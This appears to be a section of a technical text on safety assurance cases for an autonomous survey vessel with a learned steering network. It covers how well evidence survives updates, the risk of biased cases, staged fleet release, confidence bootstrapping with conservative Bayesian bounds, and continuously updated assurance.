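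Assurance cases suit rules that set goals without prescribing how to meet them, as the MASS Code does. *The transformation of maritime operations* (Molloy, 2025) recommends them for such rules, but reports that unfamiliarity with this kind of rule has delayed approvals even for trials. *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) argues that the case should cover the vessel, shore station and communications throughout their life cycles. One of Twomey's worked examples is a fire in the remote operations centre, which a case about the steering network alone would miss. Twomey also warns that there is limited empirical evidence that autonomy makes shipping safer.

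### Which evidence survives an update

If the operator retrains the network, the case has to show which evidence still applies. The table applies when the hull, sensors, waters and mission stay the same.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Does it survive an update to the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of simulator and vessel | Does the simulated vessel behave like the real one? | Measurements of hull and thrusters do; runs with the controller need repeating |
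| Random simulated encounters | How often does the network fail in its expected work? | No, but repeating them is cheap |
| Search for failures | Which situations does it handle badly? | The old cases remain useful as tests, but the search needs repeating |
| Sea trial | Does the whole vessel work in real water? | Mostly for the equipment; for steering, only with an argument that the new release is no worse |
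| Hazard analysis | What can go wrong even if nothing breaks? | Mostly, but the possible causes need review |
| Formal proof | Is a stated failure impossible under stated assumptions? | Not if it concerns the network's parameters; possibly if it concerns a separate protective layer |
| Training records | Do the test scores mean what they seem to mean? | No, because the new data need their own checks |
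| Monitor tests | Does the monitor catch this network's mistakes? | Only in part, because the new network may make different mistakes |
| Expert judgement of past faults | How dangerous would each known fault be here? | Yes for most equipment faults, but not for steering errors |
| Hours in service | Does the vessel perform in real work as expected? | Only in part |

Hours in service measure the failure rate most directly, but they lose the most value as evidence when the system or its operating conditions change. Hours from before the change can still help, but only up to a point. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving, where the benefit of more failure-free winter scenarios levelled off at a limit set by the assessor's initial assumptions.

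### Cases written to persuade

The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, and they choose both the top claim and the evidence to include. A developer who ran five searches for failures can report only the one that found none. The finished diagram looks complete because every claim has something beneath it, and a busy official may check that the boxes are full without asking what is missing. The developers might also have found more faults if they had spent the time on testing instead of the document.

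This objection has merit, and the Autosub studies show that honest people can produce the same effect. Nobody hid the pessimists' estimates, but the figures sent to the owner for approval came from the optimists.

One reply is independent review. The reviewers need the raw logs and the unsuccessful tests as well as the finished case, and the developer should not be able to replace reviewers who object. Independence helps only if the reviewers are good at finding errors. The owner can test this by having someone plant five known mistakes in a copy of the case, such as a simulator result from the wrong release. If the reviewers find only two, their approval deserves little weight.

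The other reply is to record doubts in the case itself. Bloomfield and colleagues include personal bias and missing hazards among the doubts to consider, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They held two workshops where outside specialists looked for defeaters in the team's templates. For the survey vessel, one engineer could be paid to argue that it will hit a kayak within a year. The case should then record the best counter-arguments and the answers to them, including any counter-arguments that nobody could answer.

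Developers can defeat this remedy too, by recording weak objections that are easy to dismiss. It is therefore useful to check what changed as a result. If forty recorded doubts led to no new test, no lower claim and no change to the vessel, recording them probably served to persuade.

Even a careful case may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that thorough assessment before operation can fail badly. The owner should therefore release the vessel in a way that limits the damage if the case is wrong.

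### Release in stages

Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone has misjudged the survey vessel and it fails dangerously once per 800 hours. If they have, and the owner releases fifty such vessels at once, each working ten hours a day, the fleet will have about 19 dangerous failures in the month it takes to recognise the problem and stop the vessels. A single vessel would average 0.4 failures in that month, so it would probably have none. Starting with few vessels gives people time to discover the problem before it causes many failures, though it doesn't make each vessel safer.

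The owner could plan four stages.

1. The vessel completes its 200-hour sea trial with a safety crew aboard.
2. One vessel works without a crew in restricted waters, away from the shipping lane, with a support boat nearby.
3. Three vessels work in the whole area covered by the claim, under close supervision from shore.
4. Ten vessels work under normal supervision, before the owner considers a larger fleet.

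Each stage has to provide evidence for the next. Five hundred hours without a failure away from the shipping lane provide very little evidence of how the vessel will handle traffic in the lane. During the second stage, the owner should therefore also send the vessel into the lane with a crew aboard. The Autosub3 campaign progressed similarly, from open-water runs to shorter missions under the ice and then to longer ones.

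Before the stage begins, the owner also needs to write rules for returning to an earlier one. After a dangerous failure, every vessel with the same release should stop or return to an earlier stage until the cause is known. The rules should also cover warning signs. If the network's true rate is one dangerous command per 1,250 hours, the chance of two or more in 500 hours is about 6%, and the chance of three or more is less than 1%. Two in 500 hours could trigger an investigation, and three could trigger a return to the previous stage, even if the monitor prevented every accident.

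Going back to an earlier software release is not always safe. For example, if the yard has fitted a heavier sonar since release 1.0 was tested, nobody has tested that release on the vessel as it is now. Supervisors may have to tie up the vessel while engineers find out which release, if any, suits the new load.

Updates also need to be released in stages. The operator can put release 1.1 on one vessel while the other nine keep release 1.0. This delays improvements for most of the fleet, but it stops a bad update from reaching all ten vessels at once.

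### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a way to decide how long each stage should last, containing the risk of a new system while using its safe operation to justify wider use. The method requires enough confidence in the next limited period, which Salako and Muhammad call a "confidence horizon", rather than proof at the outset that the system will be safe for its whole life. If that period passes without a failure, the evidence supports a longer one.

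The lower limit on the chance of a clean period comes from conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Suppose that before the trial the survey vessel's assessor is 90% confident that it fails at most once per 100,000 hours. After T clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is at least the smallest value of

[0.9 × e^(−ε(T + t)) + 0.1 × e^(−q(T + t))] / [0.9 × e^(−εT) + 0.1 × e^(−qT)]

Here ε is one failure per 100,000 hours, and q is the failure rate if the assessor is wrong. Since q is unknown, the calculation uses the value above ε that gives the worst result. The table shows how long the next period can be if the owner wants at least a 95% chance of no dangerous failure.

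| Clean hours so far | Longest next period |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 200 | 500 hours |
| 700 | 1,250 hours |
| 1,950 | 2,200 hours |
| 4,150 | 3,000 hours |

The trial needs a safety crew because, before any operation, the assessor cannot exclude a 10% chance that the vessel will fail almost at once (first row). After 200 hours without a failure, the owner can justify 500 more, because a vessel that bad would almost certainly have failed already.

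These periods depend heavily on the initial 90% confidence. With only 50% confidence before the trial, 200 clean hours would justify about 40 more. The method therefore can't replace the assurance case, which has to supply the initial confidence. It also relies on the same assumptions as the sea-trial calculations, including that the hours are independent.

The periods cannot keep growing. Even a vessel that fails once per 100,000 hours has a 5% chance of failing within about 5,100 hours. A fleet of ten, each working 3,000 hours a year, would complete those hours in two months. A larger fleet has to use shorter periods or accept a higher chance that one of its vessels will fail. The risk also adds up over successive periods, so the chance that all four periods after the trial pass without a dangerous failure is only guaranteed to be at least about 85%.

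There is also a moral objection, because other people on the water bear the risk while the owner gathers evidence, and a clean first period may be luck. Limiting the period reduces their exposure but does not obtain their consent. Strigini (2023) describes the intended safeguard as "assured operation leads observed operation", meaning that the owner has grounds for confidence in each period before it starts. Strigini also observes that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy when that probability is uncertain. Anyone who gives a harbour master the 95% figure should therefore explain that it depends on an initial judgement of 90%.

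Frequent learning interrupts this process. With one, three and then ten vessels in use, the first three periods after the trial take about four and a half months. A version replaced every year could complete them, provided the developers can justify 90% confidence in each new version. A version replaced every month would still be in the first period when the next one arrived. A vessel that learns continuously on board would never have a fixed version to take through the stages.

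Before each new period, the owner should also review the detailed records of failures and near misses from the last one, because a count alone can make the vessel look safer than it is.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

A paper assurance case soon goes out of date when a vessel's software, equipment and surroundings keep changing. Researchers are therefore developing cases that update themselves as new evidence arrives. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with three phases.

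Before release, engineers link each claim to the proofs or tests that support it. During operation, monitors check the assumptions and track a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a set level, such as 0.95, the system reopens the claim. After a change, the links show which claims are still valid, which have failed and which are uncertain, so engineers can repeat the most important work first. For the survey vessel, a 1.8 m wave would reopen the claims that assume waves of at most 1.5 m, and a new network would reopen the claims about steering.

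Abeywickrama and colleagues have built the first phase, but the operational and update phases remain proposals. They demonstrated the first phase using the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software rewrites parts of the argument when results from one verification tool change, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, went further with updates during operation. Their method combines evidence from development with safety measurements over recent periods. Confidence rises while there are no violations and drops promptly when one occurs. They chose this quick response over an exact Bayesian calculation. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a system that detects traffic cones around roadworks.

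A rule like this must be applied carefully at sea, because a broken recorder also logs no violations. If the survey vessel's radar stops detecting small boats, its log will show fewer violations and the confidence score may rise. The score should therefore rise only when the vessel has met other boats and independent checks show that the recorder was working.

Measurements can also mislead. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis using learned perception, with a safeguard that disengages the perception system when the aircraft strays too far. At least eight successful disengagements in ten taxi operations would count as validating the safeguard. Taken alone, that is weak evidence, since a safeguard that works only half the time would pass this test about 5% of the time. In another example, more useful to the survey vessel's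 owner, operators relax the point at which the safeguard acts but continue to measure it against the original requirement. If they changed the measure as well, the record would no longer show a gradual loss of safety.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* identifies combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system throughout its life as research challenges. The clearest example from a real vehicle at sea is still the Autosub3 campaign of 2009, when three experts judged the new faults and an owner made a new decision. That update was slow and partly subjective, and its arithmetic was open to question, but a named person was responsible for it.

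The survey vessel's owner could use the newer tools while keeping that responsibility with people. Software could lower the confidence score and immediately restrict the vessel, for example by sending it back to sheltered water. A person would have to read the evidence and sign the decision before the score could be raised enough for the vessel to enter the next stage.
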